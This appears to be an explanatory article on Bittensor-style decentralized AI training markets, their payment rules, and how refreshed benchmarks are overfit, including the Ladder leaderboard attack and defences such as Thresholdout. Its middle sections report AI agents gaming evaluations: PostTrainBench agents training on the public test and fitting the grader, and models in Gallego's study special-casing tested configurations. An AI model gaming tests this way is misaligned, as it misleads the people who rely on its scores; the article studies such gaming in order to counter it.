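# Decentralized AI training markets with continuously refreshed benchmarks, and how miners overfit them

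## What these markets are and why they renew their tests

A decentralized AI training market is a network that pays people for improving AI systems, and anyone may enter. A participant submits a trained model, a software agent, training code or an update to a model still in training. Other participants test the entry, and the network pays the entrant in its own cryptocurrency according to the score. No company chooses the entrants or supervises their work, so the network relies almost entirely on the test to judge it. Some of these markets use a refreshed benchmark, a test whose items are continually replaced, in some cases every day, so that entrants cannot win with memorised answers. Entrants can still find ways to raise their scores without building anything better.

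Most of the markets run on Bittensor, a blockchain whose main token is TAO. According to Bittensor's *The network*, the AI work happens off the chain, in separate markets called subnets. Each subnet has its own number, task and rules, while the chain records who takes part, combines the scores and issues new tokens. An owner registers the subnet and writes its rules. Miners, a term borrowed from Bitcoin, do the work the rules specify, which may be training language models. Validators test that work and report scores, and stakers put their tokens behind a validator in return for part of its earnings. A subnet has room for 256 participants by default. When it is full, a newcomer replaces the lowest-ranked participant whose initial protection period has ended.

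Bittensor has room for 128 subnets, according to the project's *Subnet Deregistration* (updated 3 August 2026). Once every place is full, registering a new subnet removes the one whose token has the lowest smoothed price, excluding any less than four months old. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, twice the 64 that Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, found in records running to February 2025. A subnet's survival therefore depends on what buyers will pay for its token, and the quality of its test matters only so far as buyers notice it.

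### One payment round

On Subnet 37 (SN37), for example, miners fine-tune language models, which means they take models that have already been trained and train them further. Macrocosmos, the company that developed the market, describes the process in its public code repository, *Finetuning Subnet*. A miner uploads a finished model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and writes a short record to the blockchain. The record enters the model in a particular competition and proves when the miner submitted it, which matters because the rules favour earlier submissions.

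Validators then download the entries and run them on newly generated text. They measure each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the text, on every batch. The miner whose model has the lowest loss on the most batches ranks first. Each validator proposes how to divide the miners' pay by sending the chain a list of weights. On SN37, only the best model in each competition gets a weight above zero.

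The proposals will often differ, because validators may draw different batches of text, and one may be careless or colluding with a miner. Bittensor merges the proposals using a rule called Yuma Consensus, which Bittensor's *Emissions* describes. A validator's influence grows with its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have committed. For each miner, the chain finds the highest weight that validators with about half of the stake would support, and lowers any higher weight to that level. It then multiplies the trimmed weights by stake, adds them up for each miner, and divides the miners' pay in proportion to the totals.

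The same page has a worked example with three validators and three miners. The last row below adds what the miners would have earned without the cut.

| | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A (stake 40) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator B (stake 35) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator C (stake 25) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Highest weight with majority support | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
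| Share of miners' pay | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |
| Share without the cut | 33.5% | 34.5% | 32.0% |

Validator A proposes a weight of 0.60 for miner 1, but A holds only 40 of the 100 units of stake. A and B together hold 75 units and both support a weight of at least 0.20, so the chain cuts A's weight to 0.20. Miner 1's total is then 40 × 0.20 + 35 × 0.20 + 25 × 0.10 = 17.5. The three totals add up to 67, so miner 1 receives 26.1% of the pay. Without the cut, A's weight would have raised that share to 33.5%.

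Validators have their own reason to stay close to the majority. The chain keeps a running record of how strongly each validator has backed each miner, and it pays validators according to that record and the miners' earnings. A validator who spots a good miner early earns more once the others catch up. These rules protect the market against a dishonest minority as long as no small group controls half of the stake. But Lui and Sun found many subnets where a small group did.

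Yuma Consensus enforces agreement about scores, but it cannot check whether the scores mean anything. If every validator honestly runs the same bad test, they will all agree, and the chain will pay the miners who score best on it.

Payment follows at the end of a cycle that lasts 360 blocks by default. The chain adds a block every 12 seconds, so a cycle takes 72 minutes, though an owner can stretch it to about a week. The newly created tokens that a subnet pays out are its emission. They come in the subnet's own currency, alpha, which the recipient can exchange for TAO. The standard split gives 41% to miners, 41% to validators and their stakers, and 18% to the owner. Since an upgrade of October 2026, which Bittensor's *Releases* lists as v481, owners can change the split once a week within limits:

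| | Standard share | Limits since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 41% | at least 33% |
| Validators and stakers | 41% | at most 50% |
| Owner | 18% | 0% to 33% |

The network issues about 3,600 TAO a day, half the rate before December 2025. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, valued the daily flow at roughly $1.2 million in March 2026, when one TAO cost about $345. Subnets get very unequal parts of it. In Bittensor's example, miners on SN4, one of the larger subnets, share 147.6 alpha per 72-minute cycle, with each alpha priced at 0.0566 TAO. That is a little over 8 TAO, or about $2,900 at the March price. If a subnet of that size paid only first place, one miner would collect the whole sum every cycle until somebody beat the entry or the miner's own selling pushed the price down.

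Many subnets pay their miners far less than the official split implies. According to *State of Bittensor* (2026), a report by the trading firm FalconX, 67 of 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of their miners' rewards on 16 April 2026, and only 20 were destroying none. The rules at the time favoured subnets whose tokens people did not sell, which gave subnets a reason to withhold tokens that miners might sell. Bittensor has since changed the formula so that a subnet loses part of its claim on new TAO when it withholds miners' pay. The percentage in the rules may still be far from what a particular subnet's miners receive, so their actual rewards are a better guide to its incentives.

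### Whole models and shared training runs

On SN37, each miner submits a complete model to compete against the others. Macrocosmos' *pretraining whitepaper* describes the same arrangement for SN9, where miners do the first and largest stage of a language model's training. On both subnets the winner receives the entire reward, while some other subnets give each miner a percentage.

*Gradients* (2025) presents a variant in which fine-tuning tasks arrive one at a time. The system sends each task to several miners, typically 10 to 20 for a language model and 15 to 25 for an image-generating diffusion model. The miners work in parallel, and each chooses how fast the model learns, how many examples it sees at once, and whether to add altered copies of the data. The system then scores the results on data held out from training and on synthetic tests, and pays miners in proportion to performance.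 The test changes with every task because each task uses different data.

In a shared training run, by contrast, there is only one model. Each miner computes an update to it on their own machines, and the network merges the updates before training continues. In the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) covers a distributed run that trained a model with 72 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Validators in such a market have to work out how much a single update helped, which is harder than comparing two finished models because one update changes the loss only slightly.

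The harm from gaming the test also depends on what miners submit. A miner who fits a whole model to the test takes money from rivals but doesn't change their models, while an update fitted to the test goes into the model that everyone is training.

### Why a fixed public test fails

Suppose a subnet scored its entries on a fixed list of 1,000 published questions, and the best model trained without them answered 700 correctly. A skilled miner might spend a month on better training and reach 720. Another miner could train a model on the questions and their answers in an afternoon and score close to 1,000. If the subnet pays only the top scorer, the skilled miner earns nothing to cover a month of computing bills, and will probably leave or start training on the answers too.

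Test questions are difficult to keep secret on an open network, because validators need them to run the test, and anyone with enough stake behind them can become a validator. The scoring program is usually public as well. SN37's code, for example, carries a licence that lets anyone copy and run it. This openness is useful because miners want to know what they are competing on, and validators who ran different programs would report different scores. But it also lets miners run the scoring themselves as often as they like, adjust the model after each attempt, and submit only when the result looks good enough to win.

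Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law the wording most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A test score can be a fair guide to ability among models whose makers never thought about the test. Paying for the score changes how the makers behave, so the score no longer relates to ability as it did before.

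It can break in three ways, and a designer needs to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

Sample overfitting means scoring well on particular test items because the miner used those items, or feedback on them, to build the entry. The obvious example is the miner who trains on the 1,000 published answers.

In distribution overfitting, a miner's model improves on new items from the same source but not at the uses the test is meant to represent. For example, if a program writes new arithmetic puzzles every day from five templates, a miner could train a model that solves all five types but still fails on a customer's accounts. Such a model has learned the test distribution, which consists of the source and the rule for drawing items from it.

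In scoring-rule gaming, miners exploit the formula that turns answers into points. If an automatic grader gives longer answers higher scores, a miner can train a model to pad its answers.

Overfitting of this kind doesn't require a cash prize. Clark also describes PostTrainBench, from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the research group Thoughtful Lab, in which AI agents train another language model to do better on a given benchmark. Some agents trained the model on the public test, which is sample overfitting, and some fitted the model to the grader, which is scoring-rule gaming. The agents had no tokens to win, but a score to raise and access to the test were enough. Miners on an open subnet have both and can also earn money.

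### Nous Research's subnet 6

Nous Research, a developer of open language models, applied the remedy on Bittensor with its "finetuning-subnet". It lists the release under 29 January 2024, with the description "Evals on-chain". The market, subnet 6, paid miners for fine-tuned models, as SN37 later did, and its test used new material every day.

*The open-source AI research organization Nous Research announced the establishment of a subnet* (2024), a ChainCatcher news report from the following day, describes Nous's objection that traditional benchmarks rely on public datasets, which developers can easily exploit. The resulting scores are high but hide what the models can really do, and developers end up chasing scores that mean little.

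Nous built its own test on text from another Bittensor market, SN18 (Cortex), which produced a continuous stream of output from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Validators on SN6 used that text to run the test. Taostats' *Subnet 6 (zeta)*, a description from March 2024, calls the result "the first-ever continuous fine-tuning benchmark" and the first Bittensor subnet to use another subnet's data. Bittensor's *Subnet 6*, an April listing that names Nous as the owner, has the same wording. The claim to be first looks like the project's own description, and neither page compares the benchmark with earlier efforts.

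A blockchain records when each model was submitted, so validators can test it on text produced later. If SN18 produces a piece of text on Tuesday, a model that a miner submitted on Monday cannot have trained on it. When every test item is newer than the model, the miner has no answers to memorise. This protection weakens when validators reuse older text, or when miners can keep resubmitting after seeing how earlier entries scored.

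Nous's design had a more basic limit in what it measured. According to ChainCatcher, the validators were to agree on which model came closest to GPT-4's performance, while the wider aim was to reward open models that met users' needs. These goals overlap, since a good imitation of GPT-4 would be useful for many things, but they are not the same. A miner could collect large amounts of GPT-4's output and train a model to reproduce its habits of phrasing and layout. That model would predict each day's fresh text better than its rivals did, whether or not it helped users more. Daily renewal supplied new items, but they all came from GPT-4, which left room for distribution overfitting.

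The subnet's developers were still changing it in its first weeks. Hugging Face's *finetuning_subnet_leaderboard*, a copy of the public ranking, records a switch to Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 26 February 2024. The subnet did not last under Nous, and SN37 later took over its task. Macrocosmos, which developed SN37 with Taoverse, calls SN6 "the previous fine-tuning subnet" and said it would build on that experience. At first, SN37 also kept SN6's source of test material, SN18, which supplied new text daily.

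Bittensor's Subnet 6 is now Numinous, a forecasting market. Miners submit an agent's code, and validators run it in a closed environment, as TAO Daily's *How a Miner on Numinous (Bittensor Subnet 6) Outperforms Gemini* describes. The agent gathers information and gives probabilities for future events, so miners cannot look up the answers beforehand.

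## Work out which kinds of overfitting a renewed test can stop

A score can overstate what an entry is worth for three different reasons, and fresh test items deal with only one of them. Suppose a validator puts 400 questions to a model, which answers 80% correctly. With an unlimited supply of questions from the same source, its average would settle at 76%. On the questions customers really ask, the same automatic grader would give it 65%, and an expert who read those answers closely would accept only 60%. The 20 points between the score and the expert's verdict split like this:

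| Part of the gap | In the example | Miners widen it by |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error on the items drawn | 80 − 76 = 4 points | sample overfitting |
| Difference between the test distribution and real use | 76 − 65 = 11 points | distribution overfitting |
| Difference between the formula and the ability wanted | 65 − 60 = 5 points | scoring-rule gaming |

If the validator draws the questions after the miner has submitted the model, the 4 points are luck, which averages to zero over many draws. The typical size of this luck is the standard error (SE), which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p of correct answers on n questions, or about 2 points here. Four times as many questions would halve it. A market that pays only the top scorer will still tend to pick a miner who got lucky.

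Redrawing the questions doesn't change the other 16 points. The figures of 76%, 65% and 60% are averages over unlimited questions, so they don't depend on which 400 the validator draws.

On a fixed test, the first part can become a bias, a consistent error in one direction, which a longer test will not remove. *RefusalBench* (2025) proves this for tests whose items have leaked into training data. If the leak shifts the expected score by Δ, the chance that a test of n items is wrong by more than ε is at least 1 − 2exp(−2n(Δ − ε)²). For a shift of 10 points and a tolerance of 5, that chance is at least 98.7% with 1,000 items and over 99.9% with 2,000.

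In the blog post *train test split* (2025), the computer scientist Ben Recht divides the problem differently. "Statistical" overfitting comes from luck on a finite test, and "adaptive" overfitting comes from looking at the same test too often. Both belong to the first part of the gap. "Contextual" overfitting, where the new data differ from the old, belongs to the second. Recht does not include bad formulas, which a market needs to worry about because the formula determines who gets paid.

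### How a hidden test leaks through its scores

Keeping the answers secret is not enough to protect a fixed test, because a participant can work them out from the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how to do it on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants there receive the test questions, submit their predictions and see a score. For questions with two possible answers, the attack goes as follows:

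1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Throw away every list that got fewer than half the answers right.
4. For each question, take the majority answer among the remaining lists, and submit the result.

With 4,000 questions, a random list gets about 2,000 right, give or take 32. The lists that survive step 3 get about 2,025 right on average, or 50.6% of the questions. One such list is useless by itself, but if the attacker starts with 1,000 lists and keeps 500, the majority answer will be right on about 61% of the questions, even though the attacker knows nothing about the subject.

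Blum and Hardt proved that, with probability 2/3, the attack beats guessing by at least a constant times √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. Quadrupling the submissions therefore roughly doubles the advantage. Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. In their simulation, the attacker submitted answers to 12,000 questions, of which only 4,000 counted towards the public score. The final submission did well on those 4,000 and no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

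Changing the questions after every submission defeats this attack completely, because the 500 surviving lists then hold clues to questions that no longer count. If a market keeps one pool of questions for a week, miners have a week of submissions to use against that pool.

An organiser could hide the scores and announce only whether a challenger beat the incumbent. But *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves that even this single bit per comparison can inflate a score at the same √(k/n) rate, if entries can recognise which test item they are facing.

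Gallego also tested a similar contest with fuller feedback. Three language models wrote programs for graphics chips, and a loop kept each new program if it beat the incumbent on a fixed set of configurations. In 53 runs the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting one, but in 16 of those it failed on a configuration that the loop had never measured, although nobody had asked the models to cheat. Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the hardware had no speed left to gain. On one task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for polynomials of degree 2, the only degree in the test. The program ran about eight times faster than the original at degree 2 but 10% slower at degree 3.

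New configurations would have exposed that shortcut, but only if the model could not list them in advance. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the hidden configuration, and models wrote special code for it that passed the final check. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran those tasks, the special code disappeared. A daily redraw from a short list has the same weakness, because a miner can prepare for everything on the list.

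### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Some markets cannot supply new test items for every submission. Two methods from 2015 let an organiser reuse a hidden test many times with a mathematical guarantee.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score. Nearly all the random lists in the attack fall short of that margin, so the attacker can't tell the slightly good ones from the slightly bad ones. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.01 allows at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions there are.

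With a suitable step, the Ladder keeps the error in the best score shown to at most order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. On a test of 4,000 questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 makes the attack on an ordinary leaderboard about ten times as effective, but raises the Ladder's bound by only 13%. No method can do better than order √(log k/n), even when participants choose all their entries in advance.

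An organiser doesn't have to guess the step. In a second version of the Ladder, a new entry must beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between them, calculated question by question. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition through this version, and the ranking hardly changed. The Ladder limits overfitting by withholding scores as well as by requiring this margin, so a market that requires a margin but publishes every score has only one of the two safeguards.

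The guarantee also assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so the organiser would need roughly 20 times as many items to keep the same accuracy against a miner with 20 registrations. Blum and Hardt suggest running the Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of for each team, so that the guarantee no longer depends on this assumption.

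*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the reusable holdout. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a participant's own estimate of a model's score, usually the score on the training data, with the score on the hidden data. If the two differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the participant's estimate, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the organiser needs new hidden data.

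For m questions, a budget of B and a tolerance of τ, all the answers are accurate with probability 1 − β if the hidden set has on the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

items. The first factor is what the organiser would need if participants fixed all m questions beforehand. The second is the price of letting them adapt, and it depends on how often they overfit rather than on how often they ask. An honest participant can therefore ask an enormous number of questions.

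Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Without Thresholdout, an analyst who checked the attributes against both sets and kept the 500 that looked most useful got a reported accuracy of over 63%, when the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, although the researchers used less noise than the proof requires.

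Somebody has to hold the hidden data and run the algorithm honestly. A company can do this for its own competition, but an open network has to trust all its validators to do it.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

These attacks are worst cases, and ordinary competitors seem to overfit much less. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

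Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original methods. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that gains on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. So after years of reuse, the larger problem on these benchmarks was in the second part of the gap, which drawing a new test from the same source would not change.

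Blum and Hardt suggest an explanation for the good behaviour: researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder without knowing it. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, reply that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several scores, because an entry can then be "best" in many ways. The number of test items needed grows with log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k.

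They also attacked saved copies of four language-model benchmarks. Each entry was a random rule for sending each question to one of two existing models, and they combined these rules by majority vote, much as Blum and Hardt had done. One form of feedback showed the attacker only new records in the overall score. The other showed an entry's score on every task unless an earlier entry had already outclassed it. The table shows how often the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

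| Benchmark | Overall records only | Task-by-task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 61.2% | 100% |

The attacker needed 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in normal development. It is more of a concern in a token market than on Kaggle, because a subnet that pays according to a reused test rewards miners for overfitting it. Kaggle decides the final ranking on a separate set that it uses only once, so overfitting the public score doesn't help a contestant win.

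### Renewal that follows the models' mistakes

Redrawing a test daily from one source doesn't change the test distribution. Some benchmarks instead have people search for cases that the current model gets wrong and add them to the data. This changes the distribution, so it might close some of the second part of the gap. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) worked out the limits of this method.

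In the basic setup, builders can always get the error rate down to ε on any data. Annotators then find the cases in real use that the model gets wrong, and the next round mixes these with the earlier data. The final product is a majority vote of the models from all rounds.

Suppose ε is 1% and the starting data match real use. In the second round, half the data are the first model's mistakes. The second model is wrong on at most 1% of all the data, so it is wrong on at most 2% of that half. Both models therefore fail together on at most 2% of 1%, or 0.02%, of real cases. The same reasoning applies to a third model. A vote of the three fails only where at least two of them do, which is at most about 0.1% of real cases. Three rounds reduce the error from order ε to order ε².

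More rounds don't guarantee a lower error. On some problems the error can stay above ε²/8 however long the process runs, because later models may get wrong cases that earlier ones got right. Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The error levelled off above zero on both datasets, although a perfect score was possible. A design that nests three-round processes inside one another reduces the error to order ε³ but needs nine rounds of data collection.

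Wrong answer keys make this problem worse. No model can learn a random label, so a search for questions that models get wrong keeps turning up the same mislabelled items. If these items are more than a fraction ε of the data, they soon make up a substantial part of the test. A subnet that favours questions its best miners fail should therefore check the answer key before treating those questions as hard.

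The theory makes other simplifications that favour the organiser. It ignores chance error and assumes that annotators can find every kind of mistake that matters in real use. Its three-round guarantee applies to a vote among several models, whereas a winner-takes-all subnet pays for only one.

### Practising the format of the test

Models can gain a large advantage on a test without having seen any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. For the same amount of computing, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

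The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to be statistically significant. When only the older models received the extra training, they outscored their untrained versions by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' initial lead.

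To check whether the newer models had memorised MMLU, the researchers used ARC and HellaSwag, two tests that normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so the change in format produced the lead. This lead also disappeared after older and newer models had equal practice.

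New multiple-choice questions every day would not have removed such an advantage. The preparation behind it is worth paying for if the buyer wants a model to answer multiple-choice questions, but it is worth little to a buyer who wants a knowledgeable model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such preparation as acceptable or at least unavoidable, and recommend giving every model the same preparation before comparing them. In a market, validators would have to fine-tune each entry before scoring it, which would make every evaluation more expensive.

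### Training and testing on one distribution

The *Optimization Guide* for the Connito AI subnet tells miners that validators measure each model's loss on held-out text from the same distribution the miners train on. The guide calls this the "Alignment Principle" and presents it as a safeguard, arguing that "you cannot game a separate benchmark" and can score well only by improving the model on the target domain.

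Much of this is right. Miners have no side test whose format they could practise at the expense of the main job. Memorising the training text won't help a model much on text it has never seen, and according to the guide itself, fitting a narrow slice of the data backfires when the test data shift. If the held-out text is new each time, the first part of the gap comes only from luck.

The argument doesn't settle the second part, because the distribution that training and testing share may not match what users need. If the domain is medicine and the text for both comes mostly from English-language journals, a miner has no reason to improve how the model handles patients' questions in Spanish.

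Truong, Wang and colleagues show in *Strategic Evaluation* how this can get worse with repetition. In their model, an evaluator draws k tasks per round from a distribution that never changes, and a developer gradually learns which kinds of task come up. Their upper limit on the harm grows with kt/(kt + F), where t is the number of rounds and F is the number of tasks that matter to society. If F is 400 and the evaluator draws eight tasks per round, the limit reaches 9% of its maximum after five rounds and 50% after 50.

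Truong and colleagues simulated the process with questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and an evaluator who knew about only four of eight relevant skills. When the distribution stayed fixed, the harm kept growing over 200 rounds. When the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of the weight each round towards a gap it had discovered, the harm rose at first and then fell. They suggest finding such gaps through users' reports of failures and regular audits of what the test covers. Connito AI would need such information from outside its own text, because a held-out sample has the same gaps as the training data.

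The third part of the gap also remains, because loss is an imperfect measure of usefulness. It averages over all the words in a text, including those nobody cares about. Suppose a third of the words in a collection of contracts are boilerplate, and 1% state the terms a lawyer would check. A miner who cuts the loss on the boilerplate by 0.1 lowers the average by 0.033. Another who cuts the loss on the important terms by 1.0 lowers the average by only 0.01, and so ranks below the first.

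## Choose where the new test items come from

However often a market replaces its test items, miners can still prepare for whatever the items have in common. The source of the items determines what that is, how long miners wait for a score, and who pays to produce the test. Bittensor's subnets and Numerai, an older forecasting tournament, have used five kinds of source:

| Source of new items | Used by | What miners can prepare for | Main cost |
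|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages from a public corpus | SN9 | the corpus's topics and style | downloading text |
| Text written by another model | SN37 | the other model's habits | running that model |
| Program-made puzzles and recent code changes | SN1, SN37, SN100 | the program's templates, or fixes already published | building and checking the generator |
| Future events | Numerai, Numinous, Synth | the kinds of event | waiting for the outcome |
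| Rival miners | SN1, SN34 | rivals' methods | paying rivals and checking their items |

### Random pages from a public corpus

Bittensor's *Subnet 9* describes SN9's original test, which measured each model's loss on randomly chosen pages of Falcon RefinedWeb, a public collection of web text. This kind of test is easy to renew because the next word on the page is always the answer, so nobody has to write questions or check answers.

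The pages are public, so a miner may have trained on the text that a validator draws, but the corpus is too large for this to help much. In 2024 SN9 switched to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from a larger collection called FineWeb. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues) gives FineWeb's size as 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is more than 2,000 tokens per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model, so such a model could not memorise even a tenth of the collection.

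Macrocosmos' *Pre-Training* blog announced a change of datasets in May 2024 because language models depended on their data even more than the company had first thought. RefinedWeb's lower-quality text had been holding the models back. Miners trained on whatever the validators tested, so choosing the test corpus in effect also chose the training data. In *LLM pretraining*, Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues (2024) admit that miners have "no incentive to use multiple training datasets" and that this may limit the models.

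Their own results show the effect. The table gives the perplexity of SN9's best models and some well-known models on three collections of text.

| Model | WikiText-103 | Falcon RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| SN9, 700 million parameters | 15.89 | 15.57 | 15.21 |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.50 | 23.89 | 19.50 |
| SN9, 7 billion parameters | 7.08 | 13.65 | 8.59 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.56 | 11.06 | 9.94 |
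| Mistral-7B | 4.93 | 9.11 | 7.18 |

SN9 paid miners based on the smaller model's loss on RefinedWeb. The model's perplexity was 35% lower than GPT-2 Large's on RefinedWeb, and 19% and 22% lower on the other two collections. Much of the gain, but not all of it, carried over to text that didn't affect payment.

SN9's larger model, with 7 billion parameters, competed after the switch to FineWeb-Edu. It beat Falcon-7B by 14% on that corpus but was 8% worse on WikiText and 23% worse on RefinedWeb. Falcon-7B had the advantage of being trained on RefinedWeb, but it had no such advantage on WikiText. Macrocosmos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SN9 matched Falcon-7B on every test. They also take the models' results on other benchmarks as evidence that miners weren't overfitting. Those results are good evidence against memorisation, but the larger model's results across the three corpora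 look like distribution overfitting.

In January 2025 the Bittensor subnet's developers replaced the single corpus with a mixture: 35% code, 30% FineWeb, 25% FineWeb-Edu, 5% scientific papers and 5% mathematics from two datasets. This gave miners a reason to train on more kinds of text, though in proportions that suited the test, since a given improvement on code counted seven times as much as the same improvement on mathematics.

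The mixture also relied on more outside services that could fail. In March the FineWeb-Edu download broke for several days and seemed to block evaluation in other competitions too. The developers then changed the software so that when a source fails to load, validators skip it and redistribute its weight. The contest between whole models ended when SN9 relaunched as IOTA, a shared training run. Macrocosmos' *News and updates* (2025) dates the relaunch to 2 June 2025.

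### Text written by another model

According to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 37 Incentive Mechanism*, SN37 later switched from SN18's text to text from SN1, another subnet whose miners run language models, because SN1's text was consistently higher in quality. The original competition was for chatbots, which validators scored by their average loss on the generated answers, according to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 37 Competitions*.

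That rule rewards miners for copying the generator, including its mistakes. Suppose the generator, when asked for the capital of Australia, writes "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time. One miner's model gives Canberra a 99% probability and Sydney 1%. Its average loss is −(0.9 ln 0.99 + 0.1 ln 0.01), or 0.47. Another model copies the generator's 90–10 split and wins with a lower loss of 0.33, even though it is less sure of the right answer.

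The same holds for any question. If p is the generator's distribution of answers and q is the model's, the average loss is

H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) measures how unpredictable the generator is, and no miner can change it. KL(p‖q) measures how far the model differs from the generator, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals p. The best possible entry is therefore a perfect copy of the generator, including its errors and the phrases it overuses. This is fine for a buyer who wants a cheap substitute for the generator, but a market meant to produce better models than the generator needs another test.

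SN37's later competitions combined four tasks:

- multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, which SN1 wrote from Wikipedia;
- lists of words to sort alphabetically;
- instructions with a list of rules that the answer must follow;
- a small sample of FineWeb, scored by loss.

Taking the answers from Wikipedia makes copying a generator's phrasing less useful. But a miner could have any language model write millions of similar questions from Wikipedia, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice on the format alone can raise MMLU scores by several points. The rule-following task is even easier to prepare for, because the public code lists every possible rule and a miner can practise each one.

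### Puzzles that a program can make

A program can write word-sorting items without a language model. It picks some words, sorts them to get the answer, and shows the miner a shuffled list. It can make endless items this way with almost no compute. Quinque, Brady and Cruz (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks*, call this "asymmetry-based scoring", because making a question with its answer is much easier than answering it. They note that few useful problems have this property and that nearly right answers are often hard to score.

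Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Apex* documents a harder example, the NIST Assembly competition on SN1. Miners submit a program that controls a simulated robot gripper as it fits parts onto a board. Each evaluation has 64 random episodes, eight for each combination of four peg counts and two levels of clutter. An episode combines up to seven kinds of step, such as stacking rings on a peg.

The generator had faults in version 0.7.1. No program could complete a stacking step through its own actions, and twisting and screwing steps never appeared because their numbers rounded to zero. The developers fixed both in the next version. In the version after that, they raised the weight of stacking from 1.70 to 5.00 and cut the weight of keys, another kind of step, from 5.20 to 2.60. They also made the task change partway through an episode so a fixed plan would no longer work.

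Random draws didn't reveal or repair these faults, because every draw came from the same faulty program. An organiser can catch such errors before paying anyone by writing a simple solver for each kind of step and checking that it can score. Repeatedly changing the weights also hurts miners, who may spend weeks on keys and then find them worth half as much.

### New code from GitHub

SN100, a subnet called Platform, takes coding tasks from changes that developers make to public software. Its generator is SWE-Forge, which TAO Daily's *How Subnet 100’s SWE-Forge is Turning GitHub Activity Into a Living Benchmark* describes. It works in five steps:

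1. It searches GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, for merged pull requests, which are code changes that a project has accepted.
2. It collects each change's description, history and code.
3. A language model labels the task easy, medium or hard, so that the system doesn't waste computing on trivial or hopeless cases.
4. An AI agent explores the project in an isolated environment and writes tests. Some fail on the old code and pass on the new code. Others pass on both, to detect whether a solution breaks something that used to work.
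5. A language model reviews whether the tests and the description match the original change.

These tasks are closer to real work than word sorting is, and a computer can check the solutions. They take more work to make, since an agent has to explore a project and run its code for each one. Unusually, the solution is already public when SWE-Forge creates the task, so an agent with internet access could look it up, and a recently trained model might have seen it. A miner could also run a similar search of GH Archive and prepare for the most likely tasks.

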